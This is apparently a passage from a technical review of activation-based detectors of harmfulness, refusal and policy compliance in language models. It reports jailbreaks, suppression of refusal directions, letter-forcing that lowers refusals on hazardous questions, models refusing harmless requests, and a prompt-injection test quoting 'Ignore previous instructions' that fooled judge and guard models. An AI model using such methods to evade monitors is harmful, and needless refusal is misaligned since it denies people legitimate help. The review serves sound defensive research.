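The cases that help separate harmfulness from refusal are harmless instructions that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. For example, Llama-3 refused a harmless question about the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". At the last instruction token, refused harmless instructions scored as harmless on average, and harmful instructions that the model answered scored as harmful. These results were reversed at the last template token, so the score there matched whether the model was about to refuse.

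Zhao and colleagues also took a difference-of-means direction at each token. In Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of only about 0.1. To test whether the directions have different effects, they appended a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. More perceived harm should therefore push the model toward "Certainly", while more refusal should push it toward "No", the word that resembles a refusal. The table shows the main results for Qwen2.

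| Instruction | Change to the activations | Answer before | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | add harmfulness direction | No | shifts to "Certainly" |
| harmless | add refusal direction | No | generally stays "No" |
| harmful | subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | shifts to "No" |
| harmful | subtract refusal direction | Certainly | generally stays "Certainly" |

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from harmless instructions, the model tended to answer "Certainly", meaning that the instruction was harmful. Making the model less inclined to refuse should not make it judge an instruction to be more harmful. The refusal direction may therefore have acted directly on the choice between the two answer words, which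 could hide an effect on the judgement.

The experiment also added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question, but added the refusal direction to the whole input, because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. Part of the contrast between the two directions may therefore come from which tokens were changed. A stricter test would use the same tokens for both directions and neutral answers such as "red" and "blue".

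Harmfulness also influences refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, though it was much less effective in the other two models. Refusal may depend on an earlier assessment of harm, along with other information.

Training can weaken the link between recognizing a request as harmful and refusing it. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of harmful instructions being answered, the models began to answer new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness scores barely changed. A detector based on these scores could still recognize harmful requests after such training, but it would not reliably predict whether the model would refuse them.

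### How well the harmfulness score classifies

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the score at the last instruction token. It averages the score over all layers and flags an instruction if the result is positive. They computed the means from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, which makes the detector training-free in Rachmil and colleagues' sense. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, on prompts where each chat model had made a mistake. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard's second, in percent.

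| Prompts the chat model got wrong | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Jailbreak by suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreak by persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreak by template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |

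Latent Guard does better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, although the chat models misjudged all of these prompts. Its results on persuasion are weaker, partly because persuasive wording sometimes made the instruction look harmless even in the activations at the last instruction token. The other two methods mostly suppressed refusal instead.

Latent Guard did worse on text unlike its calibration examples. On ToxicChat, a set of user conversations with chatbots, the Llama-3 and Qwen2 versions caught 32% and 34% of the unsafe messages, compared with 47% for Llama Guard. The Llama-2 version caught 73% but correctly passed only 35% of the safe ones. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 39.5% of the hateful texts. Adding a small number of examples from the same dataset to the calibration set raised this to 91.9%. The last two figures cover only hateful texts, so they don't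 show whether false alarms also increased.

Harmfulness is a far more general property than adherence to one firm's discount rule, and models are trained on a great deal of data about it. If a harmfulness detector still needs calibration examples similar to the text it will be used on, a compliance detector probably does too.

### One direction or several

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. They then asked the model whether instructions from this category could cause harm, while subtracting different harmfulness directions. Subtracting the category's own direction made the model answer "No" every time, compared with 32% of the time for the political campaigning direction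 and 52% for the average direction over all categories.

By this measure refusal looks much more uniform than harmfulness. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, nevertheless found many directions that control it. They used gradient descent to search for several perpendicular vectors $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ such that every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \cdots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

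other than zero, causes refusals when added and reduces them when suppressed. Because no coefficient may be negative, these combinations form a cone. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in smaller models.

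Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Suppose a layer takes an activation's coordinate along the first direction and, if it is positive, adds it to the coordinate along the second. An activation at (3, 1) becomes (3, 4). If we set the first coordinate to zero before this layer, the second stays at 1, so removing the first direction has weakened the activation along the second. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect between perpendicular refusal directions. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer.

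Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of them together had a larger effect, and suppressing four or more had a larger effect than suppressing the difference-of-means direction. This suggests that several separate signals contribute to refusal. The model could still add these signals together before deciding whether to refuse, so the result does not show that it makes several separate decisions. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimized all the directions to produce the same target responses, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

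In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of prompts. Most of the categories contain prompts that a model should not simply answer, such as those that concern crime or hate speech, ask for something the model can't do, leave out necessary information, or treat the model as a person. One category contains harmless prompts that models refuse by mistake. For each category, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 32 of its prompts and 32 ordinary ones.

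In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety categories were more similar to one another than to those about missing information or the model's limits. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues, whose categories were all types of harm, found much higher cosines. Even cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 may overstate how much the categories have in common, because most of the directions used the same pool of ordinary prompts, and any peculiarity of that pool would appear in all of those directions.

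Yet the 11 directions had nearly the same effect when Joad and colleagues steered with them. In all three models they tested, adding any of the directions raised refusals of harmful and ordinary prompts together. The directions differed most in the style of refusal they produced. Some led the model to cite a policy, for example, and others led it to ask for missing context.

### Why different directions can have the same effect

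A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation's first coordinate represents the model's tendency to decline, and the model declines when that coordinate exceeds 1. The second coordinate indicates whether the request is forbidden, and the third whether information is missing. Ordinary requests lie at (0, 0, 0), forbidden ones at (4, 4, 0), and incomplete ones at (4, 0, 4).

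The two difference-of-means directions are then (4, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 4), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either one raises the first coordinate by the same amount, so both cause refusals equally strongly. They differ only in the second and third coordinates, which could determine whether the model cites a policy or asks for details. Any direction with a large enough positive first coordinate would also work, so a cone of directions can control a decision that depends on a single weighted sum.

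Suppressing directions can reveal differences that adding them does not. The table shows where the two kinds of request end up after each change.

| Direction suppressed | Forbidden request | Incomplete request |
|---|---|---|
| none | (4, 4, 0), declines | (4, 0, 4), declines |
| forbidden | (0, 0, 0), answers | (2, −2, 4), declines |
| average of both | (0, 2, −2), answers | (0, −2, 2), answers |

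Joad and colleagues found much the same pattern. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but refusal rates stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the categories about missing information, the model's limits and treating the model as a person. Suppressing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reduced refusals in every category.

They also analyzed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation by a small number of active features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a topic or style. This is consistent with the model representing a general readiness to decline along with information about the reason. If so, a linear probe could predict whether a model is about to decline, even though no single difference-of-means direction captures everything that leads it to do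 so.

### The same direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, provide evidence that languages share a refusal direction. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and repeated the two interventions. Suppressing the English direction made models comply with many more harmful requests in every language. Suppressing the German, Chinese or Thai direction also increased compliance across languages, and adding a direction generally reduced it. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel.

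These results make it unlikely that the direction merely responds to particular words, because German and Thai prompts share few words. It could still be responding to topic, which translation does not change.

Yoruba was an exception. Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The direction still had an effect in Yoruba, but the requests didn't reliably activate it.

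Separation between harmful and harmless prompts was also weaker outside English. Wang and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score, which is higher when groups are compact and far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although the model refused far more reliably in German. Good separation evidently does not guarantee that harmful prompts lie on the side where the model refuses.

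A detector with a fixed threshold can fail in another language even if the same direction still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts in English score around 10 along that direction and harmless ones around 0, so the threshold is 5. If the scores in another language are around 4 and −6, the direction separates the two groups just as well, but the detector flags almost nothing. The detector would need a separate threshold for each language.

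### Hazardous questions with a letter for an answer

Researchers can also test what the refusal direction tracks by keeping the question and changing the form of the answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question twice, once as multiple choice with an instruction to reply with one letter, and once as an open question without the options.

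The models refused a substantial share of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it usually refused in open form as on questions it never refused. Its refusals were therefore due to the format rather than a lack of knowledge.

The activations also changed with the question format. For the questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended runs, the cosine with the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Plainly harmful prompts scored 0.34. If the direction represented the hazard in the question, the two versions should have scored about the same. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern much more weakly, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

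The two versions differ both in the form of the answer and in whether they include the options. A further test kept the question and options unchanged. Adding the instruction to reply with a single letter lowered the probability that Llama would begin with a typical refusal word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling it only that the question was multiple choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. This test measured the output, not the refusal direction, but it makes the letter instruction the most likely reason for the change in the activations too.

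Epifantsev and colleagues also disabled the ten attention heads (parts of the model that pass information between tokens) that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of a refusal word in Llama rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. So choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, though most of the suppression of refusal remained.

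These results fit Zhao and colleagues' account, in which the refusal direction follows what the model is about to do. Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure a separate harmfulness direction, so the model may still have represented the questions as hazardous while choosing a letter. A change in output format could shift a detector's scores even when the content is the same. A company that calibrates its detector on free-text replies and then requires its agent to reply in JSON would need to check whether the threshold still works.

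### Policies that have nothing to do with harm

Refusal provides the best evidence for the claim that activations linearly encode information relevant to a model's decisions. Directions found with a few hundred labelled examples affect whether a model declines new prompts, and this holds in many models and languages. Declining is a matter of compliance with a request, not adherence to a rule.

A perfect readout of the landscaping agent's decision to decline would give the same score whether the customer asked for 15% or 30%, though only one of those refusals breaks the rule. A harmfulness score wouldn't distinguish them either, because neither request is harmful. The agent can follow the rule against emojis without refusing anything.

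A refusal readout could still form part of a compliance check, because it might show that the agent is about to decline. If a program has already worked out that the customer is asking for no more than 15%, the company could step in before the customer sees the refusal. The check would read the agent's decision from the activations and rely on the program to supply the rule and apply it to the request.

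This works less well on finished conversations, because a second model may readily discuss the landscaping dialogue even though the agent in it refused. Sadhu and colleagues tested how well the refusal direction predicts violations of regulations, a task that involves reading a case rather than declining to answer.

Joad and colleagues come closest to studying policies unrelated to harm, because they include requests that a model should decline for lack of information or ability. But declining such requests is a general norm that models can learn in training. None of their categories tests whether a model's activations change correctly when a new rule in the prompt makes the same refusal right or wrong.

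Training is probably also why refusal is so easy to find in the activations. Developers train models on many examples of declining harmful requests, often with similar opening words, and a single internal signal for declining would be an efficient way to produce those refusals. The Yoruba results are consistent with this, since the direction had less effect in that language, where the models had not learned to refuse reliably. Models get no such training on a firm's own discount rule, so the strength of the refusal direction gives little reason to expect an equally clear direction for following that rule.

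## Classifying compliance without training

Rachmil et al. and Sadhu et al. each built a detector of rule adherence from cases labelled as following or breaking a stated rule. Neither detector fits its weights by gradient descent. Rachmil et al. measure how far a case lies from compliant cases, while Sadhu et al. project it onto a difference of means. Only the projection is linear, so good results from it are stronger evidence for linear encoding.

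### How the whitening detector works

Rachmil and colleagues build the whitening detector from synthetic conversations. For each rule in DynaBench's policies, GPT-4o writes three customer prompts, and for each prompt it writes some responses that follow the rule and some that break it. The researchers take 100 of these examples for each of the benchmark's twelve policy categories, such as transactions or information leakage. They use the compliant examples among 80 of them to define the region of compliance, and the other 20, which include violations, to choose a layer and a threshold.

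The labels look reliable. A judge model, GPT-5.1, agreed with 98% of them, and people who checked 100 examples agreed with the judge on 95.

A model reads each compliant example, and the detector records the last token's activation at every layer. Suppose there are $N$ compliant examples with activations $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ at one layer. The detector computes their mean and covariance:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - \mu)(a_i - \mu)^{\top}$$

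The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how compliant activations vary. Its eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ are perpendicular directions, ordered from the most variation to the least, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along $u_j$. The detector keeps the top 15 of these components and gives a new activation $a$ the score

$$s(a) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{15} \frac{\big(u_j \cdot (a - \mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}}.$$

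A high score means a suspected violation. Dividing by $\lambda_j$, the whitening step, scales each deviation by the usual variation in that direction. If compliant cases have a standard deviation of 4 along one component and 1 along another, a case 4 units from the mean scores 1 if it deviates along the first and 4 if it deviates along the second.

Without the limit of 15 components, the formula would be the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a point is. That distance requires the inverse of $\Sigma$, which does not exist when $\Sigma$ is estimated from only 80 examples. After the mean is subtracted, $N$ activations sum to zero, so they span at most $N - 1$ directions. Each Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 numbers. Even if all 80 examples were compliant, they would vary in at most 79 directions. The variance in the other 4,017 would be zero, and the full formula would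 divide by it. If half the examples are violations, only about 39 directions have any variance.

Keeping 15 components solves this problem, but the detector then misses any violation that differs from compliant cases only in the discarded directions. The 15 components are the directions in which compliant cases vary most, and violations may not stand out in those directions.

The detector computes a separate mean and covariance for each layer. It picks the layer whose scores have the highest AUROC on the labelled calibration examples, then the threshold that maximizes the share of violations flagged minus the share of compliant cases flagged. For most categories in Llama-3.1-8B, it picks a layer between 25 and 32, though for some it picks an earlier one. On the test dialogues, AUROC peaked at 0.93 in an early layer for information leakage and at 0.98 in a late layer for transactions.

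With only twenty examples, luck can easily decide which of the 32 layers scores highest. If ten of the examples are violations, the AUROC of a layer with no information has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Because of this search, the whitening detector also has its own selection null, which may differ from the one Sadhu and colleagues measured.

### Why its success does not establish linear encoding

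The whitening score is a sum of squares, so the boundary between flagged and unflagged cases is an ellipsoid around the compliant mean. A linear detector's boundary is flat, so the whitening detector can separate some cases that no linear detector can.

For example, in the earlier two-coordinate picture of the discount rule, adherent cases lay at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and violating ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line could separate them. Suppose each coordinate also has a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adherent cases then vary a lot along the diagonal through (1, 1) and hardly at all along the other diagonal. Violating cases lie about 1.4 units out along that other diagonal, or 14 standard deviations, so they score about 14, while most adherent cases score between 1 and 2.

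The same example shows the danger of discarding components. If the detector kept only the component with the most variation, the adherent cases would score about 1 and the violating ones close to 0, so it would rank almost every pair in the wrong order.

When a property is linearly encoded, the whitening score can detect it too, but less well than a projection on the right direction. Suppose that, after whitening, compliant activations follow a standard normal distribution in each of 15 dimensions, and that violations have the same distribution shifted by 3 along the first dimension. For a random violating case and a random compliant one, the difference between their first coordinates is normal with mean 3 and variance 2. A projection on the first dimension therefore has an AUROC of

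$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(2.12) \approx 0.98,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

The norm has to add up all 15 dimensions. The squared norm of a compliant case has mean 15 and variance 30, and that of a violating case has mean 15 + 9 = 24 and variance 30 + 4 × 9 = 66. The difference has mean 9 and variance 96. If we treat it as roughly normal, the AUROC is

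$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{96}}\right) = \Phi(0.92) \approx 0.82.$$

The 14 dimensions without a signal add only noise, which lowers the norm's score by 0.16, but the norm does not depend on where the shift is. The table compares the norm with a projection onto the true difference of means when violations are less uniform.

| Each violation is shifted by | Difference of means | Norm |
|---|---|---|
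| 3 along the first dimension | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 3 along one dimension, chosen at random | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 3 or −3 along one dimension, chosen at random | 0.50 | 0.82 |

In the second row, the difference of means points equally along all 15 dimensions and picks up only part of each shift. In the third row, the shifts cancel and leave no direction to project on. Shifts could well cancel with real policies too, since an agent can break a discount rule by being too generous or too strict. The norm can also be computed without examples of violations, although Rachmil and colleagues use some to choose the layer and threshold.

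Extra components can make classification worse. If the whole signal were in one dimension, raising the number of dimensions from 10 to 50 would lower the norm's AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.72. When Rachmil and colleagues varied the number of components over the same range with Llama-3.1-8B, F1 stayed between 71.2% and 75.4%. This suggests the signal is spread over many components, though F1 and AUROC don't always change together.

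### Results on DynaBench

On DynaBench, Rachmil and colleagues used surrogate models to read finished dialogues. The results therefore show how well violations can be detected from the way a model processes a conversation, not how the agent decided to commit them.

With five different surrogates, the whitening detector's F1 ranged from 66.8% to 86.0%. To interpret these figures, one needs to know what a useless detector would get. By Sadhu and colleagues' count, the test set has 543 dialogues, of which 49.2% are violations. A detector that flags every dialogue has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.492, so its F1 is

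$$\frac{2 \times 0.492 \times 1}{0.492 + 1} \approx 0.66.$$

The table shows each result's difference from that baseline, in percentage points. The scores of the judges and guard models come from the paper that introduced DynaBench. DynaGuard is a guard model fine-tuned on about 60,000 examples from the benchmark's training set.

| Detector | F1 (%) | Compared with flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
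| Whitening, best of five surrogates (Qwen2.5-7B) | 86.0 | +20.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 | +7.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 70.1 | +4.1 |
| Whitening, worst of five surrogates | 66.8 | +0.8 |
| *Flagging everything* | 66.0 | 0 |
| Linear probe, better result | 63.8 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 60.7 | −5.3 |
| Linear probe, worse result | 44.7 | −21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.9 | −45.1 |

The best surrogate still looks good by this standard, but the worst is barely better than flagging everything. The choice of surrogate matters more than the choice between whitening and DynaGuard. A company would have to compare surrogates on its own labelled dialogues, which would add to the method's cost.

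A detector can score below the baseline and still carry information. Llama Guard 3 gets 20.9% because it flags few policy violations, but those it flags may well be real. The linear probes' low scores could also come from bad thresholds rather than bad directions.

The paper's figures differ between tables. Qwen2.5-7B scores 86.0% in one and 82.2% in another, and Llama-3.1-8B scores 75.6% and 74.3%. The lower figures also appear in the paper's first version, so that table may be left over from it. Both models score higher than DynaGuard-8B with either set of figures.

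The comparison with DynaGuard is not quite even. The whitening detector gets invented examples for the rules it will be tested on and a threshold for each category, while DynaGuard has to apply the text of a policy without examples. A company might use the two this way, but the 12.9-point gap doesn't show that activations contain information that DynaGuard cannot detect.

Whether the detector outperforms a language model as judge also depends on how strong the judge is. Rachmil and colleagues checked GPT-5.1 before using it to validate their invented examples. Given the policy and the dialogue, it agreed with 96% of the labels on DynaBench's test set. On a set this balanced, that means an F1 of about 96%, ten points above the best whitening result.

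The detector's advantages are speed and price. It adds 0.03 to 0.05 seconds when the company already has the activations from the agent that wrote the response. Otherwise, a surrogate model has to read the conversation first, which brings the total to nearly a second, compared with 1.47 seconds for GPT-4o-mini and 2.71 for DynaGuard-8B. Rachmil and colleagues put the one-time cost of preparing all twelve categories at about $23. Each check then costs less than $0.001, compared with about $0.007 for the judge.

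Raising the number of calibration examples per category from 100 to 750 increased F1 for Llama-3.1-8B slightly, from 74.3% to 77.7%. The source of the examples mattered less. F1 was 74.7% when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them instead of GPT-4o.

### One compliant region or several

Rachmil and colleagues assume that compliant responses occupy a consistent region of activation space. This is doubtful for all policies together, since the whitening score's AUROC on DynaBench rose from 0.67 with a single mean and covariance for all twelve categories to 0.84 with a separate mean and covariance for each.

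A likely reason is that activations vary greatly with the topic. A compliant reply about discounts may be closer to a violating reply about discounts than to a compliant reply about data privacy. Pooling the categories treats that variation as normal, which hides smaller deviations from breaking a rule.

Rachmil and colleagues also merged related categories into broader groups:

| Number of groups | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
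|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

With one group, F1 is about the same as it would be if the detector flagged everything. Four groups did better than twelve, perhaps because the detector could estimate each mean and covariance from more examples. Four is also the best of the settings tried on this test set, so its advantage may shrink on new dialogues.

A difference of means is much less sensitive to topic. Sadhu and colleagues computed one direction from all 20 of their regulatory domains, and its AUROC was 0.953, compared with 0.952 for a separate direction in each domain. Each compliant text in their data has a violating counterpart from the same domain, so the domain's topic largely cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. The whitening detector subtracts only the compliant mean, so a change of topic counts as a deviation.

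### Why the linear probes did badly

The linear probes test linear encoding more directly than the whitening detector does. If they failed because no weighted sum can separate the cases, the second premise, that a linear function is enough, would be false for DynaBench.

The hypothesis of Rachmil and colleagues suggests such an explanation. If compliant responses form one region and violations lie outside it in many directions, a flat boundary will miss some violations, as in the lower rows of the earlier table, but a norm would still detect them.

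But the type of text also changed between fitting and testing. The invented examples have one prompt and one response, while the test dialogues have several turns. The violations can differ too. In one invented example, a customer asks for the largest available discount. The violating agent offers 20%, and the compliant agent politely declines to name a figure. A probe fitted to examples like this could learn to label generous responses as violations and guarded ones as compliant. It would then label the landscaping agent compliant, although that agent broke the rule by refusing a discount.

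Such a change can lower F1 sharply without affecting how well a detector ranks cases. Suppose a linear detector's suspicion scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each class, with a mean of 0 for compliant cases and 1.5 for violating ones. Its AUROC is 0.86, and with a threshold at 0.75 its F1 on a balanced set is 0.77. If longer conversations lower every score by 1.5, the AUROC is still 0.86 but F1 falls to 0.37. If they instead raise every score by 1.5, F1 falls only to 0.72.

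This asymmetry favours a detector that measures distance. Dialogues with several turns differ from the single-turn examples, so they will tend to lie further from the compliant mean whether or not they break a rule. The whitening detector's errors will then mostly be false alarms, and on a balanced set even a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 66%. A linear probe's scores can shift towards either class, and if they shift towards compliance, its F1 can fall far below 66%, as it did in the worse of the two probe results.

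Sadhu and colleagues found the same effect on their own data. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, had an AUROC of 0.908 but an F1 of only 0.145 with its original threshold. Setting the threshold on the compliance data raised its F1 to about 0.80, so the original F1 understated what the model could detect.

Sadhu and colleagues also tested their difference-of-means detector on DynaBench, where its performance seemed to depend on the calibration data. On the training and test split that Rachmil and colleagues published, its AUROC was 0.46, and even the best layer reached only 0.53. When the detector was calibrated on some of the test dialogues and scored on the rest, its AUROC was 0.784. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the low scores to their 512-token limit, which cuts off many of the dialogues, but that limit applied to both results and so cannot explain the difference between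 them.

The 0.784 isn't good evidence that rule adherence is linearly encoded, because word choice alone is almost enough to predict the labels within the test set. It does show that a single projection can rank these dialogues fairly well when the calibration examples resemble them. The low probe scores and the high whitening scores are therefore both weak evidence about whether adherence is linearly encoded. A better test would be to calibrate the probes on dialogues with several turns and then measure their AUROC.

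### Longer dialogues, agents with tools and prompt injection

The whitening detector did not do worse on longer dialogues. Rachmil and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 for conversations of six or more turns and 0.85 for those of three or fewer. For policies that require information from several turns, such as a rule about a customer who repeats a request, F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the rest. The groups may contain different shares of violations, which alone would change F1, so these figures are better evidence that length does no harm than that it helps.

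A larger change of format did cause trouble. τ-bench is a benchmark in which agents use software tools to handle requests such as changes to airline bookings, under a written policy. The whitening score separated compliant from violating records with an AUROC of 0.87, but with the threshold from the original calibration, F1 was only 0.67. Rachmil and colleagues then reset the threshold with a few labelled records from τ-bench and changed nothing else:

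| Labelled records | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

About 14 labels from real conversations recovered nearly all of the loss. Invented examples alone did not produce a usable threshold, so someone has to find real violations before the detector works well. τ-bench's failure labels would not have been enough, because an agent can fail without breaking the policy. In one case, the benchmark recorded a fault because the agent called a nonexistent tool, although it had followed the airline's rules.

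Rachmil and colleagues also tried prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text meant to redirect the system that reads it. They added instructions such as "Ignore previous instructions" and an unrelated question about spam. F1 fell from 75.6% to 72.4% for whitening with Llama-3.1-8B, from 70.1% to 53.9% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 73.1% to 57.7% for DynaGuard-8B. GPT-4o-mini and DynaGuard-8B both ended up below the 66% that a classifier would score by flagging everything.

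The judge and the guard model write their verdicts as text, so an instruction to write something else can directly change the verdict. The whitening detector uses the model's activations and needs no written verdict. But the attack targeted written answers, and an attacker who knew about the detector would try to change the activations.

### The Internal Compliance Score

Sadhu and colleagues call their difference-of-means detector the Internal Compliance Score. To score a new case, they project its activation at one chosen layer onto the difference-of-means direction for that layer. Once that activation is available, scoring takes one multiplication and one addition per coordinate.

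The method is "calibrated from ten labelled pairs", according to the paper's abstract, but those ten pairs only determine the direction. Choosing the layer and the threshold takes further labels. The largest domains in the data have 500 pairs, each with one compliant and one violating text, and Sadhu and colleagues divide them as follows:

| Stage | Full calibration | Ten-pair version |
|---|---|---|
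| Compute the direction | 200 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Choose the layer | 100 pairs | 100 pairs |
| Set the threshold | 100 pairs | 100 pairs |
| *Total before testing* | 400 pairs | 210 pairs |

In a domain of this size, the ten-pair version thus uses 420 labelled texts. A company could label fewer by taking the layer from earlier work, since using one layer for every domain lowers the AUROC by less than 0.01. It would still need labels to set the threshold.

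The direction itself needs very few examples. The average AUROC over the 20 domains was 0.888 with two pairs, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with twenty, compared with 0.952 for the full calibration. The choice of pairs also mattered little. When Sadhu and colleagues drew 50 random sets of ten pairs in each domain, the standard deviation of the AUROC averaged 0.014.

These results support the fifth premise, that a few labelled examples are enough to locate the property, at least when new cases come from the same collection as the calibration pairs. Unlike the whitening results, they are also direct evidence for linear encoding, since the score is a weighted sum whose weights were computed without the test cases. However, the encoded property is whatever separates the two classes in this data, which may not be adherence to the rule. Both detectors fall to chance on a benchmark that crosses rules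 with scenarios so that neither alone predicts the verdict.

The result holds for other models. In twelve models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, the mean AUROC was between 0.948 and 0.964, with no consistent benefit from size. Fine-tuning also did little harm when the researchers recomputed the direction from ten new pairs, with each fine-tuned model's AUROC staying within 0.007 of the original model's. This is a practical advantage over a guard model, which developers would have to retrain to adapt.

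### What training would add

A small neural network with one hidden layer, which Sadhu and colleagues trained on the same activations, did slightly better than the Internal Compliance Score. Its AUROC was 0.966, compared with 0.952 for the score. With thresholds set on validation data, the network's F1 was 0.916 and the score's was 0.904. The network can combine coordinates nonlinearly, so the small gap suggests that a linear readout captures most of what is easy to extract here.

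Sadhu and colleagues found that the difference of means had no advantage over logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, when labels were scarce, even though it has no weights to overfit. Logistic regression matched or beat it on average at every training set size from 2 to 200 pairs. With ten pairs, the probe was better in 15 of the 20 domains, though only by 0.003 on average.

The two methods are closely related, which explains why their results are so similar. Suppose we train logistic regression on $n$ compliant texts, labelled $y_i = 1$, and $n$ violating texts, labelled $y_i = 0$. If all weights start at zero, the model gives every text a probability of one half. The first step of gradient descent then moves the weights in the direction

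$$\sum_{i=1}^{2n} \left(y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) a_i = \frac{n}{2}\left(\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}\right),$$

which is the difference of means. In this sense, the Internal Compliance Score is a linear probe that stops after one step. Strong regularization, which keeps the weights small, has a similar effect because it stops the probe from moving far from that direction.

Avoiding training saves little in this setting. Fitting a linear probe to 20 stored activations takes very little computation, and the probe needs the same labels as the training-free method to choose the direction, layer and threshold. Reading activations instead of fine-tuning a guard model on tens of thousands of examples saves more, but a trained probe also avoids that fine-tuning.

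Rescaling the activations did not help either. Sadhu and colleagues whitened the activations before taking the difference of means, which significantly improved detection in at most one of the 20 domains. The detector is still linear, so this does not test the norm that Rachmil and colleagues use. But it suggests that any advantage of their method comes from measuring distance in all retained directions, not from the rescaling.

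### Other detectors that need little or no training

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) describes a detector between the two methods. It computes a mean for each class, such as safe and unsafe, and compares the Mahalanobis distances from a new text to these means. It uses hidden states that the model has already computed while reading the prompt, so it adds negligible computation. It is designed for content moderation and does not apply a written company policy.

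Using distances does not always make a detector quadratic. Suppose the two classes have means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Subtracting one squared distance from the other gives

$$(a-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_0) - (a-\mu_1)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_1) = 2(\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a + c,$$

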